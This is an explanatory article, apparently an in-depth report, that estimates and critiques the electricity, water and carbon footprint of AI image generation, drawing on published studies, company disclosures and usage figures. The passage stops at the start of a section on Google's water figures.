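Where the water comes from can matter more than the amount. Researchers account for this with a water scarcity footprint, which gives each litre more weight where little water is left after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives a scarcity footprint of 1.29 billion cubic metres for US data centres, more than double the volume they consume. This implies they and their power plants draw heavily on basins that are drier than average. Direct consumption accounts for more than 40% of the weighted total.

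Much of the water used to cool data centres comes from the public supply. Li and colleagues report that nearly 80% of the water Google used to cool its own data centres in 2023 was drinkable. The water used by power plants may come from a different river basin and often isn't fit to drink, so the combined total of on-site and off-site water is a poor guide to who runs short.

A data centre can use enough water to cause a local dispute even if each image needs very little. Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought, after earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million, and local farmers objected. Microsoft's published WUE for the Netherlands is only 0.06 litres per kWh, at which one image would use about a drop of cooling water on-site.

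### When saving water takes more electricity

Microsoft's newest data centres use closed-loop cooling. Chief executive Satya Nadella says in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually* (2026) that the loop is "filled once" and that a site uses about as much water a year as a restaurant. He did not specify the restaurant's size. The comparison is plausible for on-site water, but it leaves out the water used by power plants, which accounts for all the water in the closed-loop row of the table.

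If the loop releases its heat through dry coolers, they usually need extra electricity, which adds to off-site water use. Li and colleagues warn that this could increase the overall stress on water resources.

Their own factors imply that ending evaporation in Arizona would increase total water use only if the PUE rose from 1.18 to above 1.51. Ending evaporation saves 1.63 litres per kWh of computing, while every 0.1 added to the PUE raises off-site water use by about 0.5 litres per kWh. A modern dry-cooled site should stay well below that threshold. In Washington, evaporation uses less water than in Arizona and the grid uses more, so a rise from 1.15 to 1.25 would cancel the saving.

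Dry cooling can still make sense in Washington if water is scarce at the data centre but not in the hydropower reservoirs. It also makes sense where the extra electricity comes from wind or solar. Otherwise, the operator may increase both emissions and total water use to report a better WUE.

### The 500 ml bottle

Li and colleagues' best-known estimate is that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, consumes a 500 ml bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length text responses. News stories and social media posts have often reported this as a bottle per question or per email.

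The calculation uses the same formula as the table above, with 4 Wh of computing energy per response. That figure comes from OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages, and it is nearly 17 times the 0.24 Wh that Google measured for a typical Gemini prompt in 2025. With Google's energy figure and the same US water factors, one bottle would cover about 580 prompts.

Li and colleagues defend 4 Wh as conservative, citing tests in which a smaller model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, used about 10 Wh per request on a server set up to answer quickly. But MIT Technology Review estimated only 1.86 Wh for a Llama model almost six times as large, even after doubling the GPU's energy. The requests weren't identical, and reasoning models can use far more, but 4 Wh now looks high for an ordinary answer. The water factors remain more reliable than the energy figure.

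### The United Nations report and its 29 ml

One of the few published figures for the water used to generate an image comes from the United Nations University. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimate that a standard image uses 2.9 Wh of electricity and 28.6 ml of water, or about two tablespoons.

The 2.9 Wh figure matches the average in a paper by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, which the UN report cites. One inefficient model and seven idle GPUs raised that average. The UN report calls the figure "typical" and prints it beneath a picture made with ChatGPT, although the paper did not test ChatGPT's image generator.

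Dividing 28.6 ml by 2.9 Wh gives a water factor of about 9.9 litres per kWh, a global average for electricity generation. Aczel and colleagues do not count water used for cooling at the data centre, so all 28.6 ml is used off-site. By their factor, a 1.2 Wh image would use about 12 ml, close to the result for Washington.

A global average is a questionable choice for AI. According to the same report, nearly half the world's data centres are in the United States, which is among the countries whose grids have a water intensity 43% to 66% below average. That works out to 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kWh, reasonably close to the US values that Li and colleagues discuss.

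The two sources disagree much more about hydropower. For Sweden, the UN report's factor is about 21 litres per kWh, while Li and colleagues use 6. The report takes its factors from earlier studies, several by the same research group, including *The environmental footprint of bitcoin mining across the globe* (Chamanara, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, 2023). Those factors appear to cover more than the water used at power plants. Electricity from bioenergy, for example, has over 30 times the water footprint of electricity from coal, probably because the figure includes the water needed to grow the fuel.

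Some coverage of the report applied the image figure to text prompts. The Free Press Journal's *AI could use water equal to 1.3 billion people by 2030* gives about 29 ml as the water use of a standard ChatGPT prompt, then puts the total for 2.5 billion prompts a day at 3.8 billion litres a year. These figures are inconsistent, because at 29 ml each those prompts would use 26 billion litres a year.

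Only the annual total matches the UN report. Dividing 3.8 billion litres by the number of prompts in a year gives about 4.2 ml per prompt, and multiplying the report's 0.42 Wh per prompt by its water factor gives 4.1 ml. The 29 ml figure was always for one image.

Google's figure of 0.26 ml is about a hundredth of the 29 ml figure, but it is for a text prompt rather than an image. The two figures also count water used in different places.

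| | UN report, one image | Google, one text prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.9 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 12 |
| Water counted | Off-site only | On-site only | – |
| Water per Wh | 9.9 ml | 1.1 ml | 9 |
| Result | 28.6 ml | 0.26 ml | 110 |

Comparing text with text shrinks the gap to about 16-fold (4.1 ml versus 0.26 ml). Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of what to count. *Expert Assessment* (2025) likewise attributes gaps of several orders of magnitude between published AI water figures to scope and method.

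The two text figures cover entirely different water use. Adding off-site water to Google's per-prompt figure, at the US factor of 3.14 litres per kWh, brings it to about 1 ml. With the UN report's global factor, it would be 2.6 ml.

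## What does a per-image figure leave out?

A per-image figure normally covers only the electricity used to generate the picture. It leaves out training the model, making the hardware and running the user's phone or laptop. It also counts discarded pictures the same as kept ones, so it understates the electricity used for each picture someone keeps. For a popular generator, this is probably the largest omission, because people can easily make ten or more pictures before they keep one. Training matters most when few people use a model or when its developer keeps training new ones.

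### One year of Stable Diffusion

The most detailed accounting for an image generator is in *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* (Berthelot, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which covers a free website that ran Stable Diffusion. It uses life-cycle assessment, a standard method that adds up a product's impacts from mining the raw materials to disposal. Few AI companies have commissioned such an assessment, though Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) describes one for a language model from the French company Mistral.

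The researchers included the users' devices, the networks, the web server, the GPUs that made the pictures and the training of the model in their estimate. The site had 75 million visits between August 2022 and August 2023. They assumed that half the visits led to a request, and each request returned four pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, for a total of 150 million pictures.

Emissions for the year came to 463 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 3.1 grams per picture. Users' devices and the networks caused 45% of these emissions. They also accounted for over 30% of primary energy use, which includes the energy lost in generating electricity, and over 85% of the depletion of metals and minerals.

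The exact shares for training and inference are easier to find in earlier work by the same group. *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology* (Berthelot, Jay and colleagues, 2024) puts the year's emissions at 360 tonnes, with inference as the largest source. Training caused 10% of the emissions and used 8% of the primary energy, according to Jay's doctoral thesis, *A Versatile Methodology for Assessing the Electricity Consumption and Environmental Footprint* (2024). The 2025 assessment also counts the training of earlier versions of the model, so training may have a larger share there.

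A carbon figure alone leaves out the service's use of scarce metals, which the 2024 paper compares to the amount needed to make 5,659 smartphones. Most of this use comes from making the users' own devices, whose screens and batteries require a lot of metal.

A per-image electricity figure would also have missed most of the carbon. Berthelot and colleagues measured 1.38 Wh for one inference. That must mean one image, because otherwise inference could not dominate their total. At 400 grams per kWh, that electricity causes 0.55 grams of emissions, less than a fifth of the 3.1-gram total. The rest comes from the data centre's overhead, the hardware, training, and everything on the user's side.

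The user's side is the hardest part to interpret. *The environmental impact of Generative AI*, a set of slides by the same group (Berthelot, Jay and colleagues, 2023), gives the assumptions as three minutes on a device and 6 megabytes of data per visit. A laptop drawing 30 watts would use 1.5 Wh in three minutes, slightly more than the server's consumption for one picture. The assessment also includes a share of the impact of making the device, in proportion to the time spent on the visit.

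That is a reasonable way to divide up the impact of existing devices, but it doesn't measure what making fewer pictures would save. Most people own a phone anyway and might spend those three minutes on another website. The researchers make a similar point about fixed networks, which use roughly the same electricity however much data they carry, until the operator has to expand them.

The assessment leaves out water, for lack of reliable data, and the collection of the training images, which the researchers found too opaque to analyse. It also excludes anything that happens after the user receives the picture. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video services, does count the storage of generated clips, but it too excludes sending them to viewers.

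### Training, over a million images or a billion

Repeating the whole training of Stable Diffusion would have cost too much, so the researchers repeated a small part of it on one eight-GPU server with an external power meter. They found that energy use rose linearly with the number of training steps. Jay fitted the line to 61 short runs and checked it on six longer ones.

At 512 × 512 pixels, each training step used 1.78 Wh per server. Training version 1.5 of the model took 595,000 steps on 32 such servers, which gives a total of 33,900 kWh. This assumes that all 32 servers used the same amount of electricity, and it leaves out the data centre's overhead.

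The table divides that energy by different numbers of images. It also includes the eight-step Turbo version of *Z-Image* for comparison. Its developers report 314,000 GPU-hours for the whole training workflow but no energy figure, so the table uses an assumed power draw of 700 watts per GPU.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy | 33,900 kWh | 220,000 kWh |
| Training per image, over 1 million images | 33.9 Wh | 220 Wh |
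| Training per image, over 1 billion images | 0.03 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Generating one image | 1.38 Wh | Under 0.2 Wh |

Training accounts for most of the energy Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses if it generates a million images, but very little if it generates a billion. At 1.38 Wh per image, generation matches the energy used in training after about 25 million images. The true number is probably higher, because 1.38 Wh looks too high for this model. In a later study, a closely related model used about 0.3 Wh per image on an ordinary computer, and the 1.38 Wh measurement, taken on an eight-GPU server, probably included the power drawn by seven idle GPUs. At 0.3 Wh per image, generation would match training after about 113 million images.

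Z-Image-Turbo would have to generate more than a billion images before generation had used as much energy as training. Training took 220,000 kWh, about six times as much as for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the model makes an image in less than a second. Attributing all of that energy to Z-Image-Turbo slightly overstates its share, since the same work also produced the slower, full version. Still, the more efficient a model is to run, the longer training remains a large part of its footprint, so a figure for generation alone makes such a model look better than it is.

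A published training figure can leave out most of the energy used to develop a model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 built on earlier versions, one of which took another 15,000 kWh. Developers also use energy on experiments and abandoned attempts. The logged training runs for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models that doesn't generate images, used about 1.1 GWh, while all the GPU time the project received would come to about 5 GWh. If an image model had the same ratio, developing it would take more than four times the energy in its training figure.

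Researchers rarely measure these stages. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 studies of AI's environmental impact, found that 31 covered training, but only eight covered experiments and five covered data preparation. None treated later adjustments, such as fine-tuning and distillation, as a separate stage.

The importance of fine-tuning is less clear. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates that fine-tuned models cause only a small share of all training emissions, because a few very large training runs dominate. The review says that when many people adapt the same model, the adaptations together can use as much energy as the original training. Both could be true, since a popular model might have thousands of adaptations while most models have few.

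A company that often trains models can emit more from training than from serving its customers. The photo-editing company Photoroom says that moving its training to green energy saved over 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Its *How we measured the CO2 emissions of our AI models* estimates that generating a background emits 32 milligrams of carbon dioxide equivalent, before counting its provider's purchases of renewable electricity. Photoroom processes "millions of images daily", but even ten million backgrounds a day would emit only about 117 tonnes a year, so its training probably emitted several times as much before the move.

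### Making the hardware

The embodied impact of hardware is the energy and materials used to make it and the emissions that result. To calculate one image's share, analysts divide a server's embodied impact by the useful work the server does in its lifetime. Jay estimates that making an eight-GPU server emits 3,860 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, with memory chips as the largest source, and assumes that the server lasts four years and is busy half the time.

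On those assumptions, an image that occupies one GPU for five seconds carries about 0.04 grams of embodied emissions. If generating it takes 1.2 Wh of electricity, that electricity emits 0.48 grams on a grid at 400 grams per kWh, and the hardware adds about 8%. On a grid at 40 grams per kWh, the electricity emits about 0.05 grams, and the hardware nearly doubles the total.

Idle time also increases the hardware's share per picture. Older research cited by Berthelot and colleagues found that data-centre equipment was in active use only 12% to 18% of the time. At 15%, the hardware's share rises to about 0.13 grams per picture. Modern GPUs are probably much busier than this because demand for them is so high, and Berthelot and colleagues assumed 40% for the GPUs that made the Stable Diffusion pictures.

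The manufacturing figures are probably too low. The group based its GPU estimates on a method designed for ordinary processors and calls the result a lower bound. Nvidia has since published its own figure of 1,312 kilograms for the board that holds the GPUs in an H100 server, excluding the rest of the machine. *From Cradle to Cloud* reports that embodied emissions can be of the same order of magnitude as those from a device's electricity. For image generation, that seems most likely where the grid is clean or the servers are underused.

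Manufacturing accounts for most of the impact on metals, whatever grid supplies the electricity. The review found the same for toxic pollution. Disposal also accounts for a much larger share of toxic pollution than of the climate impact, where it is usually only a few per cent. A company can therefore buy clean electricity and still have a large impact that no figure in watt-hours or grams of carbon dioxide measures.

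### Images generated and images kept

Someone who wants a picture for a poster may reject nine before keeping the tenth. If each takes 1.2 Wh, the poster took 12 Wh. Both figures are correct, but they use different functional units, the thing a figure is given per. The calculation is simple:

energy per image kept = energy per image generated × images generated ÷ images kept

The number of pictures needed to get a correct one can change how two models compare. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained further to follow prompts more accurately. Both use the same amount of computation per picture. When prompts didn't specify where objects should go, people needed up to three pictures from the original to find a correct one as often as they did with one from the further-trained version. When prompts did specify positions, people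 found a correct picture among eight from the original for 52% of prompts, compared with 92% for a single picture from the further-trained version.

Extra training can therefore save energy overall. If a service would otherwise make 16 pictures per prompt and keep the best, Bhatnagar calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours of further training save as much energy as they use after about 134,000 prompts. If users would otherwise make only three, it takes about a million prompts. These tests measure only whether the picture contains the right objects in the right places. People also reject pictures for reasons of taste, and more accurate models may prevent fewer of those rejections.

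Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support*, measured the energy people use while trying to get a picture they like. In the study, 24 design students created four story characters each, with about five minutes per character. They used an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 running on a local computer. Each finished picture took about 0.3 Wh, according to CodeCarbon.

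Each student tried four versions of the tool. The versions made either one picture or four per prompt, and they either finished each picture in 30 steps or paused after 20, when it was still blurry but recognisable, and let the student choose whether to finish it.

Making four pictures at a time used about 1.8 Wh more per character than making one at a time, which is as much energy as six finished pictures use. Seeing more options could have saved energy by reducing the number of prompts, but any savings were too small to offset the energy used by the extra pictures. Finishing every picture used about 0.84 Wh more than pausing.

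The students' ratings of how well the tool supported their creativity didn't differ significantly between versions, but a study of 24 people could easily have missed a modest difference. In interviews, 20 of the 24 preferred getting four pictures, and 15 preferred finished ones. A service that made one blurry picture at a time would save energy, but many users would probably dislike it.

The study gives no average number of prompts per finished character, though its charts go up to 11 prompts. Paludan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Paananen and colleagues in which architecture students wrote an average of 39.2 prompts in about 80 minutes, with 8.4 consecutive prompts per idea. If every prompt returned four pictures, one idea would take about 34 pictures. Generating them would use roughly 10 Wh at 0.3 Wh per picture, or 40 Wh at 1.2 Wh per picture. Students exploring a design probably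 discard more pictures than someone making a joke for friends, so these numbers shouldn't be generalized to all users.

The researchers didn't test whether showing people their energy use changes what they do. They kept the purpose of the study from the students and asked about the environment only afterwards. Seventeen of the 24 said AI tools should tell users about their environmental impact, and the same number thought companies were more responsible for sustainability than users were. Several liked the blurry pictures better once they learned that pausing saved energy, but the students were generally unsure whether energy figures would change their behaviour. In a study by Ren and colleagues, which the paper cites, most participants who saw their consumption in familiar terms, such as hours of YouTube, wanted to go back and use lower settings for their drafts.

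## Do AI images add up to a large burden?

If people make a billion AI images a day and each takes 1.2 Wh, the total is about 0.44 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where 1 TWh is a billion kWh. That would supply roughly 42,000 US homes but is only about 0.1% of the electricity data centres use worldwide. However, the number of images is growing fast, and the energy per image on the biggest services is still a guess.

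### How many images people make

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced that people create 4 billion images a week with its products, or about 570 million a day. Eight weeks earlier, it had reported more than 3 billion a week.

The 2025 figures are already out of date. Masley quotes an estimate MIT Technology Review made that spring that ChatGPT's images would use 35 GWh a year, at 1.22 Wh each. That implies about 79 million images a day, so OpenAI's volume has grown roughly sevenfold in a year and a half.

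Google publishes running totals instead of daily rates. Its Nano Banana models had produced more than 5 billion images by 13 October 2025, about two months after launch, according to PPC Land's *Nano Banana expands to Search and NotebookLM with 5 billion images created* (2025). By 19 May 2026 the total had passed 50 billion, according to chief executive Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 200 million images a day between the two dates.

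Some other published counts cover only part of a service. 9to5Google's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images* covers the first two months of one version in one app. Business Today's *Sam Altman says Indians have created over 1 billion images* (2026) covers one country in the month after OpenAI launched Images 2.0.

OpenAI's latest rate and Google's average add up to about 770 million images a day. That total leaves out Midjourney, every other company, and everyone who runs a model at home. Google's rate has also probably risen since May. A billion images a day is a reasonable round estimate for the world, and it is more likely too low than too high.

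### The sum

The table multiplies a billion images a day by four energy figures. Most measurements of open-weight models fall between the first and third figures. The fourth is the high result from the calculation based on OpenAI's fastest response time.

| Energy per image | Energy per day | Steady power | Energy per year | Share of data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Wh | 0.2 GWh | 8 MW | 0.07 TWh | 0.02% |
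| 1.2 Wh | 1.2 GWh | 50 MW | 0.44 TWh | 0.09% |
| 3 Wh | 3 GWh | 125 MW | 1.1 TWh | 0.23% |
| 18 Wh | 18 GWh | 750 MW | 6.6 TWh | 1.4% |

The shares are based on the International Energy Agency's figure of about 485 TWh for 2025, from Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Using the United Nations University's figure of 448 TWh instead would barely change them.

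The last row is very unlikely to be right. That row assumes that eight GPUs spend six seconds on each image and work on nothing else during that time. At 570 million images a day, OpenAI would need about 317,000 GPUs generating images around the clock. In 2025, Masley took 800,000 H100-equivalent chips as an upper bound for everything Microsoft and OpenAI owned. OpenAI can probably use more chips now, but it also needs them to generate all of ChatGPT's text, train new models and keep some spare capacity.

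Generating a billion images a day would emit about 175,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 1.2 Wh per image and 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. If US data centres made all the images, generating them would use 4 to 6 million litres of water a day, or about two Olympic swimming pools, mostly at power plants.

The same calculation helps check other people's totals. Kausar, Latif and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI*, estimate that the craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli used 4,309 MWh and emitted 2,068 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 1.2 Wh per image, all of ChatGPT's images would have used that much electricity in about six weeks in spring 2025. The estimate is not absurd, but it may be too high, since only some of those images were Ghibli pictures.

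The same paper's figures for a single image are much harder to believe. One table gives 10 Wh for DALL·E 2 and 15 Wh for Stable Diffusion. Another gives 62.5 grams of carbon dioxide per image on the US grid, which implies 165 Wh of electricity at the carbon intensity listed in the same table. At 165 Wh each, a billion images a day would use an eighth of the world's data-centre electricity.

### Does personal use matter?

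Masley wrote his post because he kept seeing people shamed online for using chatbots and image generators. He takes an example from MIT Technology Review in which someone makes ten attempts at a picture for a charity flyer, using 12 Wh in total. The average American uses about 30 kWh a day, so the ten attempts add 0.04% to one day's use. (The magazine's total for the example was 2.9 kWh, but 98% of it came from three short videos.) Someone who made 25 images every day would add about 0.1%.

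If a billion people each make one image a day, the images are the same tiny share of the group's consumption as of each person's. People often reply that small amounts add up across billions of users. They do, but so does the energy those users spend on heating, cooking and driving, so images are no more important by comparison. Masley is right that an individual need not feel guilty about making a picture.

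His critics often make a different argument. In ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, now chief scientific officer of the Sustainable AI Group, says AI is moving in the opposite direction to efforts to cut emissions. Kaveh Madani, who directs the UN University institute that produced the 29 ml water figure, says "the cleanest form of AI use is no use". He asked specifically about images in an interview with Pare (2026), *'Is it really necessary to generate another image?'*.

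Part of their case rests on total electricity use. The UN University puts the figure for data centres at 448 TWh, more than all but ten countries use, and its researchers expect it to more than double within four years. That is a good reason to care about data centres but a weak reason to stop generating images, because the total would fall by only about a thousandth if everyone stopped. Masley himself expects AI to become "a gigantic part of our energy grid" and wants much stricter regulation of AI companies.

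Growth is a better argument that the burden could become large. At 1.2 Wh per image, people would have to make about 11 billion images a day, more than one for every person alive, to use 1% of 2025's data-centre electricity. OpenAI's volume has been growing between three- and fourfold a year. If the world total did the same, it would pass 11 billion a day in about two years. Few products grow that fast for long, and data centres are growing too, so the share would probably stay below 1%. Still, a calculation based on today's volume could be out of date within months.

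A small share of global use can still be a large burden locally. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) gives the example of Loudoun County in Virginia, where data centres cover 25 million square feet and use a quarter of the state's energy. Data centres strain that county, as well as places where they compete for scarce water, but images are unlikely to be a large part of the cause. The 50 MW in the sum is half the computing load of the 100 MW data centre in Masanet's example, so one data centre of that size could make every AI image in the world. Where companies build data centres, and what else they run there, affects nearby residents far more than the number of images people make.

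The remaining question is whether generating AI images is a needless use of energy, which energy figures can't settle. The policy analyst Daniel Castro argues that there is no reason to worry more about electricity for AI than for watching television or microwaving popcorn. Luccioni and colleagues answer that society can and probably should distinguish between uses of AI. If energy were limited, it might favour AI for sustainable development over AI for personalised advertising. This is reasonable, but it would apply equally to television and popcorn, so it isn't a reason to single out images.

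Evidence on what people use AI images for is limited. Montti (2026), in *Google Discovers Unexpected Patterns In AI Image Generation*, reports that Google analysed millions of Nano Banana prompts and found that people make far more than "slop" (low-value AI content). Google has an interest in that finding, and even useful images may be unnecessary.

Luccioni also objects to companies building generative AI into tools people already used, which she calls a "bait-and-switch". Google did something similar with images when it added Nano Banana to Search and NotebookLM in October 2025. Advising people to use AI less does little about features that companies turn on by default, so her criticism here applies to companies rather than their customers.

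### Compared with a human illustrator

AI could also save energy if an image replaces one that a person would have drawn. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, concluded that generating an image with AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less carbon than having an illustrator make one.

To estimate a human illustrator's emissions, the paper divides the average price of an illustration, $200, by an average hourly rate of $62.50, which gives 3.2 hours of work. It then attributes all of the illustrator's emissions during those hours to the picture. An average US resident causes about 15 tonnes of emissions a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, so the picture comes to 5,500 grams. For a resident of India, it comes to 690 grams.

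Their AI figures are rougher. They assumed that DALL·E 2 emits 2.2 grams per image, the same as ChatGPT per query, reasoning that both rely on GPT-3. The comparison is poor because DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model. Most of the 2.2 grams is a share of the emissions from training GPT-3, and the rest comes from an informal online estimate.

The paper's estimate for Midjourney relies on a remark by the company's chief executive, David Holz, that an image takes thousands of trillions of operations, perhaps 5,000 trillion or perhaps 50,000 trillion. The paper uses the highest number and assumes that an A100 chip performs 1,250 trillion operations a second at 400 watts. The chip would then need 40 seconds and about 4.5 Wh per image, which the paper converts to 1.9 grams of CO2 equivalent. But an A100 manages at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that most image generators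 use. At that speed, the same image would take nearly 18 Wh. Even then, the paper's emissions figure for a human illustrator in the United States would be over 700 times higher, so errors in the AI estimate can't overturn the result.

The comparison fails because of how it counts the human's footprint. Stefan Pauliuk, writing for IS4IE, a society of industrial ecologists, objects in *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression* that a person's yearly footprint includes holiday travel, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with making the drawing. He would count the office space actually used, and perhaps food. Luccioni made the same objection in VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* and added that "you can't compare humans to objects".

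While the paper was still under review, the researchers replied that any such accounting is hard because everything is interconnected, and that the revised version would engage more with life-cycle assessment. The published paper defends its boundary by analogy, arguing that it counts the illustrator's life but not the illustrator's parents, just as it counts the AI's hardware but not the engineers who built the AI. This doesn't answer the objection, because an illustrator who loses a commission to Midjourney still eats, heats a home and goes on holiday, so almost all of the 5,500 grams is still emitted.

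The paper also applies its method unevenly. Tomlinson and colleagues note in the section on writing that a US resident who spends a minute typing a prompt and waiting for the answer is responsible for 30 grams of CO2e, about 15 times as much as the AI, but they leave this out of the headline comparison. Adding those 30 grams to the AI's emissions for an image would cut its advantage over a US illustrator from a factor of 2,500 or more to about 170.

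A fairer test compares only the equipment, which the paper also does. Its laptop draws 75 watts for 3.2 hours, using 240 Wh and emitting about 100 grams. That is as much electricity as 200 images at 1.2 Wh each. Pauliuk also points out that people generate many AI pictures and then pick one. Paananen's architecture students generated an estimated 34 pictures per idea and spent roughly 17 minutes on each idea. At that rate, the pictures for one idea would use 41 Wh and the same laptop another 21 Wh, for a total of 62 Wh.

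On those assumptions AI uses about a quarter of the electricity, which is a real saving but far less than a factor of thousands. A student's sketch of an idea may also need much more work before it can replace a commissioned illustration. Pauliuk criticizes the method but still expects AI to do much better per picture, and it probably does for a simple job that needs only one or two attempts.

### Cheaper images, and more of them

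A saving per picture reduces the total only if AI images replace pictures that would otherwise have been made another way. Most of them can't be doing so, and exist because making them is nearly free. People make 570 million images a day with OpenAI's products, and drawing that many at 3.2 hours each would take about 230 million illustrators working eight-hour days.

Luccioni and colleagues list AI-generated art as a substitution effect, in which one product replaces another, and think the substitution is probably good for the environment in itself. They add that AI has replaced only a fraction of illustrations so far, and that direct comparisons are rare. Based on the laptop figure, AI increases overall electricity use if people make more than roughly 200 AI images for every hand-drawn illustration they avoid. OpenAI's images would have to replace nearly 3 million illustrations a day to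 avoid an overall increase.

Economists call the wider pattern the rebound effect. When something takes fewer resources to make, it gets cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels part of the expected saving. Suppose the energy per image halves. If people make the same number of images, total energy use also halves. If they make 50% more, it falls by only a quarter, so half the saving is lost. If they make three times as many, it rises by half. Such a rise is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient.

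According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls. For the Jevons paradox, demand has to grow faster than the energy per unit falls.

Image generators meet the first condition, since distilled models can make a picture with a small fraction of the computation. The second is harder to test because many users don't pay per image. When 9to5Google reported on Nano Banana Pro, free users of the Gemini app could make three images a day with it and then up to 100 with the standard model. Their use is restricted by the daily limit and the wait instead of a price. Electricity is also such a small part of what OpenAI charges developers that using less would hardly lower the price. A more efficient model matters because it frees expensive GPUs, so a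 company can raise its limits, shorten the wait or put the generator into more products.

Google's text services show how growth in use can cancel a large improvement in efficiency. The company reports that the energy for a typical Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites this figure alongside Google's warning that AI may make its emissions harder to cut. Over the same year, according to Pichai, the number of tokens that Google's products process each month rose nearly 50-fold, from 9.7 trillion to about 480 trillion. Tokens and prompts are different units, and the token count covers far more than Gemini's chat app. But if the energy per token also fell 33-fold, the total energy would still have risen by about half.

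This fits Jevons' paradox but doesn't prove it. People may also use more AI because it has improved, or because companies put it in front of them. *How Hungry is AI?* states that use grows far faster than efficiency improves, but bases this on a general argument rather than a measurement of demand. A 2026 review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, found that research on such system-wide effects is limited and mostly conceptual.

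Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation is more efficient than the last. But they also cite work by Koomey and Masanet on the dot-com boom, when analysts predicted a surge in electricity use that never came, partly because data centres became much more efficient.

More use isn't necessarily bad, because the extra images are ones that somebody wanted. Masley notes in *Jevons' Paradox* that discussions of AI often treat the effect as a negative.

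OpenAI's two most recent announcements are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the total energy it uses to generate images. The number of images generated per week rose by about a third between September and November 2026. Weekly energy use fell by about a tenth if the faster Images 2.6 also uses a third less energy per image, but rose by about a third if the energy per image stayed the same.

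## What have AI companies disclosed, and what is missing?

No major AI company appears to have published how much electricity or water its image generator uses per image. Bahi searched for first-hand energy figures in autumn 2026 and found that only Google, OpenAI and Mistral publish any per-query figures. None of them gives a figure for images, and all three disclosures date from the summer of 2025.

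Elsworth and colleagues, who measured Google's text prompts for the company, summarise the other two disclosures alongside their own.

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Unit | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | "Average" ChatGPT query | 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
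| Water | 0.26 ml | 0.3 ml | 45 ml |
| Emissions (CO2 equivalent) | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Method | Metering of the whole service | Not given | Life-cycle analysis |
| Outside involvement | None | None | The French environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4 |

### Google's text prompt

Google's figure is the most informative because it comes from power readings on the machines that serve real users. It counts the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines and the building's overhead. Jae-Won Chung of the ML.ENERGY benchmark called Google's study the most comprehensive analysis so far (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data*).

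The study leaves out training and data storage. It also leaves out users' devices and the networks that connect them to Google, on the grounds that Google doesn't control either.

Google's figure for the "median prompt" is the average energy per prompt of one of the models behind its assistant. Google doesn't measure each prompt separately. It calculates an average for each model, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the average of the model that serves the prompt halfway along the list. Google's paper explains this calculation, although critics in ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* complain that Google doesn't explain what a median prompt is. The paper doesn't give the length of such a prompt or its answer.

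Google chose the median because a small number of very demanding prompts would distort the average. The median is a sensible way to tell users how much electricity a typical prompt uses, but it doesn't show how much the demanding prompts add to the total. If 90 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and 10 used 5 Wh each, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, while the average would be 0.72 Wh. Google also doesn't publish the number of prompts, as Crownhart points out, so outsiders can't calculate the assistant's total electricity use even roughly.

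Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, accuses Google of choosing the more flattering method for its emissions figure. Google uses a market-based method, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. A location-based method instead counts the emissions of the grids that supply the data centres.

Google's clean-energy purchases lowered its reported emissions for 2024 from 345 grams per kWh to 94. With the higher figure, and including the study's allowance of 0.01 grams for making the hardware, a prompt would cause about 0.09 grams of emissions instead of 0.03. The electricity for a 1.2 Wh image would cause 0.41 grams instead of 0.11. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the headline figure than of Google's paper, which gives both factors, so any reader can make the conversion.

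### The argument about Google's water

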